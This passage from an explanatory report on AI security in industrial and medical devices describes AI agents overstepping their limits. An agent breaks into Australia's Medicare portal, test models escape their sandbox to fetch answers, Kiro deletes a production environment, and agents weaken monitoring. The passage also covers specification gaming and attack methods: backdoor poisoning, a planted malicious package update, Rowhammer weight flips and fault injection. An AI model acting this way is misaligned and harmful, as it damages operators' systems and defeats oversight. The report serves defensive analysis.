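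Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a more dangerous payload. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker. The researchers gave each agent 32 tries at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if any try produced the malicious command.

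With 0.1 percent poisoned data, the largest agent did so on 92.7 percent of prompts and the smallest on 13.1 percent when the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. The attacker does not have to deliver this trigger, because such paths appear in the victim's ordinary work. A trigger made of rare characters, which the attacker would have to plant, worked on only 10.5 percent of prompts even in the largest agent. Before post-training, poisoned and clean models had almost identical general benchmark scores, at 58.5 and 58.3 percent.

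The two papers may disagree because they measured different things. A bias towards Boeing competes with all the other training data about aircraft, but nothing in the clean data contradicts a link between an unusual trigger and a fixed command.

Hu and colleagues' experiment also used far more poisoned documents than the 250 that produced gibberish. They made up 0.1 percent of the training data, or about 500,000 documents. At the rate estimated for web comments, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to plant that many. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and only the rare trigger, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4 percent of prompts. The familiar file path might work as a trigger with fewer than 500,000 documents, but nobody has shown that 250 can make an agent do something dangerous when triggered.

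Because such a small amount of poisoned data is hard to filter out, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect. For example, the range check on the pump's stop level works as well against a backdoor as against an injected sentence.

### Model files, libraries and updates

Most manufacturers receive a model after someone else has trained it. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) define the AI supply chain as everything needed to build, deploy and run an AI system, from data and weights to software libraries, cloud services and update channels. They warn that a compromise in this chain can cause common-mode failures across otherwise unrelated organisations.

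The most obvious way to corrupt a model is to tamper with its file. The file consists mainly of billions of numbers, and nobody can find a backdoor by reading them. Some file formats can also contain code that runs when a user loads the model. An attacker who obtains the file can change the model without retraining it from scratch. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted a false claim about a drug into a trained medical model, and the error spread to related answers.

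Corrupting a retrieval collection, the manuals, tickets and procedures that an assistant searches to answer questions, takes even less work because the attacker only has to change the documents and doesn't need to train anything. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an experiment in which five planted documents per question produced the attacker's answer more than 90 percent of the time. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which someone corrupts a source that a grid operator's assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. The operator is short of time and accepts the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure.

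Serving software, which loads the model and passes requests to it, has ordinary security flaws. In August 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a chain of them in Triton, NVIDIA's serving software for machines ranging from data-centre servers to embedded boards. An error message revealed the name of a block of memory reserved for Triton's internal use, and a separate function let outside users register shared memory by name without checking whether it belonged to them. An attacker with no password could combine these flaws to read and write Triton's internal memory and take over the server. The attacker could then steal the model or change its answers, even if the model file was intact. NVIDIA released a fix, but devices that have not received it remain vulnerable.

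Updates can deliver the attack. In September 2025 another security company, Koi Security, reported a malicious package that connected AI agents to the email service Postmark. The first fifteen versions worked as advertised, but the sixteenth added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the package's author. A user who inspected an earlier version before installing it would have found nothing wrong, and automatic updating would then have installed the malicious one. The method is old in software, but an agent sends messages without anyone checking each one. If a similar connector could write to a plant's controllers, a similar change could alter their set points.

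Developers often train robots and vehicles in simulation, which gives attackers another point of entry. Huq and Reyes point out that an intruder could change the friction or mass of simulated objects, causing the robot to misjudge real ones. They give no case of this happening.

### AI tools that nobody approved

Supply-chain checks cover only the software that an organisation knows it uses, but staff also use AI tools without approval, a practice known as shadow AI. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 managers and specialists at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Every organisation reported unapproved use except one, which had blocked unapproved tools early. One interviewee estimated that "close to 80 or 90%" of people used AI without approval. Users included administrators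 with elevated access to company systems, and one interviewee admitted using an unapproved tool to prepare a technical report.

Suppose an engineer pastes a pump's control program into a public chatbot and asks why the motor keeps restarting. This gives an outsider a description of the company's plant. If the engineer also copies the chatbot's correction back into the controller, a model that nobody assessed has contributed to the pump's logic, and no record shows it. Someone investigating a spill a year later would find only the engineer's name on the change.

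This example goes further than the study by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, who found people using chatbots interactively but no sign of agents or safety-critical deployment, and no major incident. However, their evidence comes mostly from senior staff, who may not know what a technician does on a personal phone. Updates can also add AI features to approved products, so an organisation that bans chatbots may still be running a model it never assessed.

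### What one flipped bit can do

A model that passes every check can still be corrupted once it is in memory. Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge. If a program reads one row of memory enough times in quick succession, charge leaks from neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. This technique, called Rowhammer, lets an attacker change data that their program has no permission to access.

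The damage depends on which bit flips. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction F. For ordinary values,

weight = ± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024).

A weight of 0.5 has E = 14, or 01110 in binary, and F = 0. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30, so the weight becomes 2^15 = 32,768. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead gives about 0.5005. Most weights in a trained network are well below 1, and nearly all of them have a top exponent bit of 0. Flipping that bit to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536. The oversized result then outweighs the other terms in every sum it enters, so later layers receive little information from those terms.

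In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) found eight bits that they could flip in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics processor (GPU). Two of these lined up with the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight. They then attacked five image classifiers, trying up to 50 positions in each model and recording the worst result.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one bit flip |
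|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.02% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |

These classifiers choose among 1,000 categories, so random guessing would score 0.1 percent. It took eight attempts on average to destroy almost all of a model's accuracy. Flips in the fraction bits had practically no effect, as expected from the arithmetic.

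For the attack to work, the attacker's program had to share the GPU with the victim's, and error-correcting memory had to be off. Two other NVIDIA processors, the A100 and a laptop RTX 3080, showed no bit flips. A hospital server that runs several suppliers' programs is more likely to meet these conditions than a sealed infusion pump, which runs no outside code. People would also quickly notice a classifier that is wrong 99.9 percent of the time, but they might notice too late if it controlled something that could do harm within seconds.

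Error-correcting memory was the recommended defence. It stores extra check bits, which on these GPUs can repair one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two, but three flips in one block can defeat it. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), from the same Toronto laboratory, tested a much stronger attack on four workstation GPUs. The attack produced between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the 2025 experiment.

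With error correction switched on, the A6000 still had about one unrepairable error an hour, and each one disabled the GPU until it was reset. The attack also gained full control of the computer, partly because the GPU kept working for about 10 milliseconds after it detected an error. Error correction is still worth having because it repairs single bit flips, which also occur by accident. Against this attack, though, it often replaces a wrong answer with an outage, which helps only if the equipment has a safe state to fall back to.

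### When the attacker holds the device

Embedded devices are often easier to reach physically than servers in a data centre with guards and locked doors. A pump controller may sit in a roadside cabinet, and anyone can buy a second-hand car or glucose monitor and take it apart. Someone with physical access can use fault injection, which means disturbing a chip's power supply, clock or electromagnetic surroundings so that it skips an instruction or misreads a value.

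Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) combined physical fault injection with a backdoor in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*. They trained small image classifiers to give a chosen wrong answer when a particular disturbance appeared in the middle of the calculation, then caused that disturbance on a common microcontroller with an electromagnetic pulse or a voltage dip. The image contains no trigger, so backdoor detectors that look for one in the input can miss the attack. The attacker must tamper with the model beforehand and stand next to the device with equipment. Someone that close to a pump could sabotage it more easily by cutting a cable, but this attack is easier to conceal because the device works normally again afterwards.

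Small devices often store weights as 8-bit integers to save memory, which also limits the damage from a flipped bit. Flipping even the top bit shifts the integer by at most half its range, whereas a flip in a floating-point number can multiply the weight by 65,536. Hommes and colleagues cite experiments in which 8-bit integers withstood single faults better than floating-point numbers did.

Physical access also makes it easier to steal the model. The simplest route is often a debug port, a connection that engineers use during development and sometimes leave open. Huq and Reyes note that it can give an attacker full control and a copy of the device's software. If the port is closed, an attacker can still extract the model piece by piece by causing faults in the device. *BarkBeetle* (2025) demonstrates this for decision trees, a simple kind of predictive model, using voltage glitches on a small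 microcontroller. The glitches were imprecise, so the attack needed many more attempts than in theory.

A stolen model costs its maker money and also helps with other attacks. An attacker who has the weights can compute adversarial examples without sending suspicious queries to a working device.

### The price of protection in a small device

Lin and colleagues found that error correction on the A6000 uses about 6.5 percent of memory and slows machine-learning tasks by 3 to 10 percent. A workstation with 48 gigabytes can spare that much memory, but a smaller embedded board may not be able to. Suppose a board has 8 gigabytes and runs a 7-billion-parameter model at one byte per weight. The model takes 7 gigabytes and error correction at the same rate takes another 0.52, leaving less than half a gigabyte for the operating system, camera images and everything else. The manufacturer would have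 to choose a smaller model or pay for more memory, which also draws more power.

To sign a model, the manufacturer computes a short digital fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The device then rejects any file that does not match. The signature needs almost no storage, but checking it takes time. At 500 megabytes per second, fingerprinting a 7-gigabyte model takes 14 seconds, which is tolerable in a scanner that starts once a day but not in a car whose driver expects to leave immediately. Checking only at installation avoids this delay but misses later tampering. A signature proves only that the manufacturer approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. The device will therefore accept a model that was poisoned before it was signed, and a check at start-up cannot detect a bit that flips later.

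Secure boot extends the check to the rest of the software. A small program fixed in the chip verifies the next program before starting it, and each program then verifies the one after it. This blocks altered serving software as well as altered models, but it requires hardware that many older controllers lack. Huq and Reyes also recommend permanently disabling debug ports, although repair technicians and accident investigators then lose a useful way to access the device. A manufacturer that loses its signing key can no longer update its own products. The protection is also not absolute, since Hommes and colleagues cite earlier attacks that used faults to extract keys from the protected areas of processors.

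Such an attack may take months on a single unit, but product lines contain thousands of identical units. If they all share a secret key, an attacker who extracts it from one unit has the key to all of them. Giving each unit its own key prevents this but requires the factory to manage thousands of keys. The units would still share the same model and its weaknesses.

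## What new risks appear when the AI can act on its own?

An agent acts on its own output, so a mistake or an injected instruction can lead to a work order, a deleted file or a changed alarm before anyone has read that output. Agents can also cause harm even when nobody attacks them and every component works as designed.

The Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies, from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, published a detailed account of these risks, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, in May 2026. It sorts them into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. The document is mainly about office IT, but its reasoning also applies to industrial plants.

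### What an agent is made of

The owner of a water works might tell a maintenance agent to maximise uptime, the share of time that the pumps are running, and let it schedule work and change alarm settings. The agent has five main parts, and errors or attackers can get in through each of them.

| Part | At the water works | What it adds to the ways in |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An LLM that reads reports and chooses the next step | It can hallucinate, or obey text that an attacker planted |
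| Tools | Connections to the work-order system, the parts catalogue and the alarm settings | Their replies go back into the model's input, and they carry its errors out to equipment |
| Memory | Notes on earlier jobs | A false note can affect decisions weeks later |
| Planning | A procedure that breaks "keep the pumps running" into jobs | Steps that are harmless alone can add up to a harmful sequence |
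| Credentials | Secret keys or tokens that log the agent in to other systems | A thief who copies a token can pose as the agent |

An agent chooses its tools by reading short descriptions of them, whereas a conventional program calls the function its programmer named. The agencies warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so a malicious supplier could exploit this to get its tool chosen.

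An attacker who steals the maintenance agent's token can bypass the model and send commands directly to the alarm system, so training the model to resist manipulation won't prevent this attack.

### Privilege and the confused deputy

Privilege means the rights an agent holds on other systems. Suppose a contractor at a waterworks can submit maintenance requests but is not allowed to change alarm settings. He writes in a request that the high-level alarm on a tank must be raised from 80 to 95 percent while his crew works there. The agent treats this as part of the job and makes the change. The alarm system accepts the change because the agent's credentials are valid.

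An AI agent can become what security engineers call a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone tricks into using its rights on their behalf. In the agencies' example, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks normal because every entry carries the agent's name.

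Prompt injection is one way to confuse a deputy, but a model that resisted every injection could still make this mistake. The contractor makes his request openly and may sincerely think the change is necessary, but nothing checks his authority. One remedy is for the agent to pass on the identity of whoever made the request, so that the alarm system can allow only what both the agent and that person are permitted to do.

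### Design and configuration

A reasonable permission becomes dangerous if nobody withdraws it. Suppose a supervisor allows the agent to change alarms during a planned shutdown on Monday. The plant's software checks this permission only when the agent starts, and stores the answer. By Friday the shutdown is over, but the agent has not restarted, so the stored answer is still "allow". An intruder who then takes over the agent's scheduling tool can use it to change alarms.

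The agencies recommend checking the agent's permission at every request and issuing credentials that expire when the job ends. With these controls, the agent can't act if the system that grants permission goes down during an emergency, so the plant must be able to handle the emergency without the agent.

### Behaviour and specification gaming

The maintenance agent can also do harm by pursuing exactly the goal its owner gave it. Suppose the agent is scored on monthly uptime, and each pump needs an eight-hour service every month. In a 720-hour month, the service reduces a pump's uptime to 98.9 percent, so the agent can keep the score at 100 percent by postponing the work until the pump fails. If the pump fails in December and takes ten days to repair, its uptime for the year drops to about 97 percent, which is worse than regular servicing would have achieved. A manager who checks the score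 monthly would see eleven perfect months before the failure.

Permission to change alarms gives the agent another shortcut. If a vibration alarm would stop the pump for an inspection, the agent can avoid the stop by raising the alarm's threshold.

Specification gaming means meeting a stated goal in a way the person who set it did not want. The agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a reboot. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a real case, reported by ABC News, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant got its user the booking but could not undo the removal.

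Rewriting the agent's goal only partly helps. The water works could count planned servicing as uptime, but the agent could then improve its score by recording breakdowns as planned servicing. Blocking some of the agent's actions is safer, whatever its goal. For example, the work-order system could prevent the agent from postponing a service past the manufacturer's limit.

### Structure

Larger systems split the work among several agents, which tend to accept each other's output. Suppose the maintenance agent asks a second agent whether a replacement seal is in stock. The parts database fails to respond, and the second agent hallucinates a "yes". A third agent books the shutdown, and the crew takes the pump apart before discovering that there is no seal. Errors accumulate along the chain even without a database fault. If five agents are each right 99 percent of the time, their errors are independent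 and nobody checks the handovers, the chain is right about 95 percent of the time (0.99^5).

The agencies describe a worse version, in which a small flaw makes agents keep replanning and handing tasks to each other until the system runs short of computing power. Some agents then fail and produce false output, which others accept. One agent selects a malicious tool, and the tool's instructions spread to the rest. No single component causes this failure, so testing each agent separately could miss it.

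### Accountability

Suppose that a tank overflows and the log shows that the agent's account raised the level that triggers its alarm. The cause could be the contractor's request, a note in memory, another agent's message or the agent's own attempt to avoid a stop. The evidence may be in four different systems. An investigator can't determine the cause by running the agent again, because the same prompt can produce a different action.

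The remedy is to record who made each request, what the model had read and which tool it called. The agencies acknowledge that such logs become so large and repetitive that the relevant line is hard to find. They also recommend denying agents write access to the logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. In another of their scenarios, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both even though the insider has no right to delete logs.

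The agencies list that scenario under behaviour, but it is also a confused deputy problem, and it destroys the evidence needed for accountability. Because the groups overlap, one measure can deal with several risks. If the water works stopped the agent from changing alarm settings, the contractor's trick, the leftover permission and the vibration shortcut would all stop working, but the agent could still postpone the servicing.

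### The Medicare portal

During an evaluation in June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending in Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released to parliament.

The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, where it found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, deleted data or kept a way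 back in.

Nobody had told the agent to break in or given it any rights on the portal, so the danger came from what it could do over an internet connection. An owner who lists only an agent's permissions would underestimate that danger.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
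| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI said it spent the 29 days between its discovery of the breach and the email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might have gone undiscovered without the email. The government's failure to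 detect the breach itself matters more for other operators than OpenAI's delay, because a plant with similar monitoring would not know that an agent had gained access.

The extent of the activity is less clear. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that deputy prime minister Richard Marles called the agent's contacts with three other government sites "entirely normal" when the government announced the breach. One of these sites belonged to the Institute of Health and Welfare, and the later timeline records a failed attempt to get non-public data there. OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites.

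It is also unclear whether anyone broke the law. In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that he did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because its conduct was technically legal.

Another incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July, involved more skill. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with safeguards deliberately off, and the models searched for the answers to the test. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says they exploited a previously unknown flaw in software on OpenAI's own systems, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use. This was also specification gaming, because the models obtained the answers without doing the test. The directorate stresses that the test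 did not reflect normal deployment.

### An outage at Amazon

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes without human intervention in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter said the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment of a system that shows customers their cloud costs. This caused a 13-hour interruption in parts of mainland China, according to Jacobs in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*.

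Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

That is true of the permission, but a conventional script deletes an environment only if someone has written the deletion into it. According to the newspaper, the agent chose this step itself, which Amazon's reply does not address. The two explanations are compatible, since the agent planned the deletion and the engineer's excessive rights allowed it to go ahead. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems, which helps in either case.

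The parties also disagree about an earlier outage. Three employees told the newspaper that it involved another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer. Amazon first said that this incident had affected no customer-facing service, and then that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". Both statements can be true only if the incident happened but did not affect AWS.

People outside Amazon learned of the December outage about two months later, and only because employees disclosed it. The company had written an internal report on the cause but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

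Such delays make it hard to estimate how often agents do harm. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. These cases can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident or how many incidents stayed private. OpenAI's review covered billions of evaluation and training runs, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. Even 1,000 incidents would be fewer than one per million runs, so harmful behaviour can be very rare in testing and still affect many organisations.

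### Should agents do only low-risk tasks?

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. They also recommend prioritising reversibility and containment over efficiency until standards and test methods mature.

Researching health spending, booking a gym class and repairing a cost display all sound low-risk, so restricting the task would not have prevented most of these incidents. The problem was what the agents could access. Restricting access would have helped at Amazon. In the Medicare case, it would have helped only if it had covered the agent's internet connection, because the agent did not use any rights it had been given on the portal.

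The case for more autonomy rests largely on speed. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* describes Australian government advice that advanced AI is cutting the time an attack takes from days to hours. Defenders are also busier. The Australian Signals Directorate issued more than 4,400 warnings of possible malicious activity in a year, up 80 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. In July 2026 the directorate said agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. It recommended starting with lower-risk uses and giving agents more autonomy as confidence grows, which is more permissive than limiting them to low-risk tasks.

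But defending against faster attacks does not always require a faster agent. Government bodies should fix long-neglected basics first and don't need the most advanced models to stay protected, according to advice reported by iTnews. For example, removing an unnecessary internet connection makes a waterworks safer however fast the attacker is, without relying on an agent to react in time.

An agent can also save time without permission to change anything. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon uses Kiro to investigate faults in its own service. After an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent delivered a diagnosis and a recommended action in under 14 minutes. The on-call engineer read them and decided what to do. Of all the agent's tool calls, 96.9 percent only read data. This is a single incident, selected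 by a team that sells the product, and it involved software, with no physical equipment to inspect. Still, if diagnosis takes most of the time, asking a person to approve the final step adds little delay.

Agents can also cause harm by reading, which was most of what the agent did in the Medicare portal. A person's approval doesn't stop every error. Amazon said that in a separate incident on its retail site, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

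Whether an agent should wait for approval depends on what a wrong action would cost as well as on how often the agent is right. Suppose an agent flags a computer as under an intruder's control and could disconnect it at once. Let p be the chance that this is a false alarm, H the harm from disconnecting a healthy computer, and L the extra damage that a real intruder would do while the agent waited for a person. If the person would decide correctly, acting alone is better on average when

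p × H < (1 − p) × L.

Suppose L is $50,000. If the computer is an office laptop and disconnecting it costs $200 in lost work, the agent should act even if nine alarms in ten are false, because 0.9 × $200 = $180 is far less than 0.1 × $50,000 = $5,000. If it is the server behind the operators' screens and losing it costs $2 million, the agent should wait even if only one alarm in 20 is false, because 0.05 × $2,000,000 = $100,000 exceeds 0.95 × $50,000 = $47,500. These amounts are invented, but they show why a fairly inaccurate agent can be trusted with a cheap, reversible action, while a much more accurate one should not take an expensive action alone. Where a response must come within a fraction of a second, a simple device such as the float switch is better than a language model.

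Expanding an agent's autonomy in steps also requires a reliable record of how it behaved at the previous step. That record may be incomplete if the agent interferes with monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI has reported that some of its agents weakened the internal monitoring meant to detect misbehaviour.

Short-staffed sites have the most to gain from an agent that acts alone, but the fewest people to notice a bad decision. A water works with one operator on the night shift could let the agent change the order of routine jobs overnight, within the manufacturer's service limits, and hold every change to alarm settings until morning. That works only if the plant can run safely on the old settings until then.

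## Where would failures matter most in medical devices?

When someone adjusts insulin at home, even fewer people are there to catch a bad decision than at a waterworks at night. The table applies the five tests of where failure matters most to the main medical uses of AI, with the most worrying first. The order is a judgement, because nobody has measured these uses on a common scale.

| Use | Worst likely harm | Can a person step in? | Reversible? | Would anyone notice? | Exposed at once |
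|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin delivery | Severe low blood sugar, which can kill | The patient, if an app only advises; nobody, if a pump acts alone | No, though eating sugar can counter a dose | Often only when symptoms start | Every user of the same dosing software |
| Implants that treat | Death from a wrong or missing treatment | Rarely in time | No, once treatment is given | Perhaps only when the patient collapses | Every patient with that model |
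| Surgical guidance | A punctured artery or a brain injury | The surgeon, within seconds | No | Sometimes only after the operation | One patient per system, but many hospitals |
| Patient monitoring | A missed emergency | Staff, if they also check the patient | Only if someone finds out in time | No, because the alarm stays silent | Every monitored patient |
| Imaging triage | A delayed diagnosis | The radiologist who reads the scan | Often | Usually, at the full reading | Every patient scanned |

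Insulin dosing ranks first because it does badly on all five tests and companies already sell dosing software to patients. An AI-controlled defibrillator would do as badly or worse. It ranks second only because the AI-equipped implants with a public record of problems monitor the heart rather than treat it.

### How UpDoc separates the conversation from the dose

On 23 December 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc (K253281), a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes. The company used the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, in this case Hygieia's d-Nav. Both devices calculate a patient's next insulin dose.

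A clinician enters the treatment plan through a web portal. The plan sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target range for blood glucose and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then types, chats or speaks to report readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, and a connected meter or sensor can also send readings.

These reports go to a cloud application with two parts, a Conversation Service and a Clinical Service. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* says that the application computes the dose from the clinician's settings, but it does not explain how the two services divide the work. Their names suggest that the Conversation Service collects the inputs and the Clinical Service calculates the dose. In the terms used for the four pump controllers, a fixed-rule program sets the dose, and something closer to a generative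 model handles the conversation with the patient.

The app can change the insulin dose by at most 20 percent per adjustment unless the clinician chooses another limit. It can raise the dose only every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, but can lower it daily. Repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks with a message to seek medical attention.

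UpDoc submitted software and cybersecurity tests, plus human-factors studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. It did no clinical testing. Patients using d-Nav enter their data on a keypad, so experience with d-Nav doesn't show how often speech recognition gets a number wrong. Neither the FDA's summary nor the company's gives an error rate for speech recognition.

The best clinical evidence comes from an earlier system. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 patients who used an Amazon smart speaker with 16 who received ordinary care. The speaker asked patients for their readings each day and adjusted their long-acting insulin by fixed rules. Vakili now runs UpDoc.

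After eight weeks, 81 percent of the speaker group had their glucose under control, compared with 25 percent of the group receiving ordinary care. The software adjusted doses an average of 7.3 times per patient, and clinicians 1.6 times. Average fasting glucose rose in the ordinary care group, so leaving doses to occasional appointments also harms patients. That harm is the main argument for accepting some risk from automation.

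The trial is much weaker evidence of safety. No patient in the speaker group had severe low blood sugar, but the group had only 16 patients, so the result is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 17 percent over eight weeks. Patients reported their own readings, and the published results include no check of the recorded numbers against the patients' meters.

The clearance also covers some later versions of the app through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a list of future changes that the FDA approves in advance. Under the plan, UpDoc can adjust default settings, add insulin products, extend the dosing features, add languages, redesign screens, and accept data in new ways. Each change must pass every automated test and keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose.

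The plan requires imported readings to match manually entered ones exactly. A file transfer can meet that standard, but a test of speech input can show only that no errors occurred in the recordings used. Adding Spanish or Mandarin might require replacing the speech or language model, but the plan does not list that replacement as a permitted change.

### What one wrong number can do

This example is invented, since each clinician sets the real rule. Suppose the rule adds two units of long-acting insulin when the average of three fasting readings exceeds 130 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the top of the example target range of 80 to 130 in the company's summary. The patient reads out 118, 121 and 116 on successive mornings, but the speech recognition records "one eighteen" as 180.

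| | Morning 1 | Morning 2 | Morning 3 | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the patient said | 118 | 121 | 116 | 118 | Dose stays the same |
| What the app recorded | 180 | 121 | 116 | 139 | Two units added |

The calculation is correct, but it raises the dose of someone who needed no increase. A range check passes the reading because 180 is plausible for a person with poorly controlled diabetes. For a patient who takes 20 units, two more is a 10 percent rise, which is within the 20 percent limit. The limit would block the increase only for someone on fewer than 10 units.

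Confusing "-teen" with "-ty" turns readings of 113 to 119 into 130 to 190, which raises doses for patients who are already on target. The reverse error, such as recording 180 as 118, leaves a dose too low, which usually does harm more slowly. A range check works better for low readings, where "fifty" recorded as 15 is obviously wrong.

Two extra units would seldom be dangerous on their own. The patient's glucose would fall, and this confusion would stop once it dropped below 113. If the patient then had low readings or symptoms, the app would reduce the dose or lock.

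But spoken symptoms reach the app through the same conversation as spoken readings. If the Conversation Service fails to record that the patient felt shaky in the night, the lock does not engage. The dose and one of its main safeguards can therefore fail together. The regulatory consultancy Innolitics similarly says in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that the greatest risk is extracting the wrong facts, rather than inventing a dose.

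Several remedies don't require a better model. A connected meter removes the need for speech. The app could repeat each number and ask for confirmation, although people may confirm out of habit. A rule based on the median reading instead of the average would use 121 and leave the dose unchanged.

Averaging more readings would also help. With seven readings, an error of 62 mg/dL raises the average by about 9, from 118 to 127, and the dose stays the same. However, the dose would also respond more slowly to a real rise in glucose. UpDoc's PCCP lets the company change the number of readings in the average, so an approved change could make the same speech error harmless or more harmful.

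Patients can also reject a dose. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reviews a trial in which 33 people with type 1 diabetes accepted 79 percent of the meal doses from an adaptive calculator, compared with 94 percent from a standard one. Some of the refusals may have been mistakes. A patient who knows that 118 is a good glucose reading might question a dose increase, but one who trusts the app might not.

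Mealtime insulin would leave less time for these checks because it acts faster than long-acting insulin. The PCCP allows UpDoc to add features such as carbohydrate counting. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* describes an older system, VoiceDiab, that suggested doses from spoken descriptions of meals. In a study of 12 people, it reduced the rise in glucose after eating, but many of them had more low blood sugar. Either the dosing rule or the speech recognition could have caused this.

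A fault in a shared cloud service can also affect many patients at once. Suppose 10,000 patients each speak one reading a day and the service gets one in 1,000 wrong. That makes 10 wrong readings a day, scattered among patients. If a faulty update raised the error rate to one in 20, the service would get 500 readings wrong on the first day, even though nobody had changed the dosing program.

### Does UpDoc contain generative AI?

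In June 2026 UpDoc (2026) announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical software to use "patient-facing large language models". The FDA's documents confirm that patients can talk to the app but do not mention a language model. The company may well use one, since Innolitics cites 2024 trade press reports that UpDoc's technology used several, including GPT-4.

The law firms Steptoe (*The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*) and McGuireWoods (*A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*) connect the June announcement to the December clearance. Innolitics was less certain and thought UpDoc might have obtained a second clearance that was not yet in the public database.

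The company's claim is hard to reconcile with the US health department's statement in September that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI device. MedTech Dive added that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Its article quoted UpDoc's chief executive but did not mention his company's clearance.

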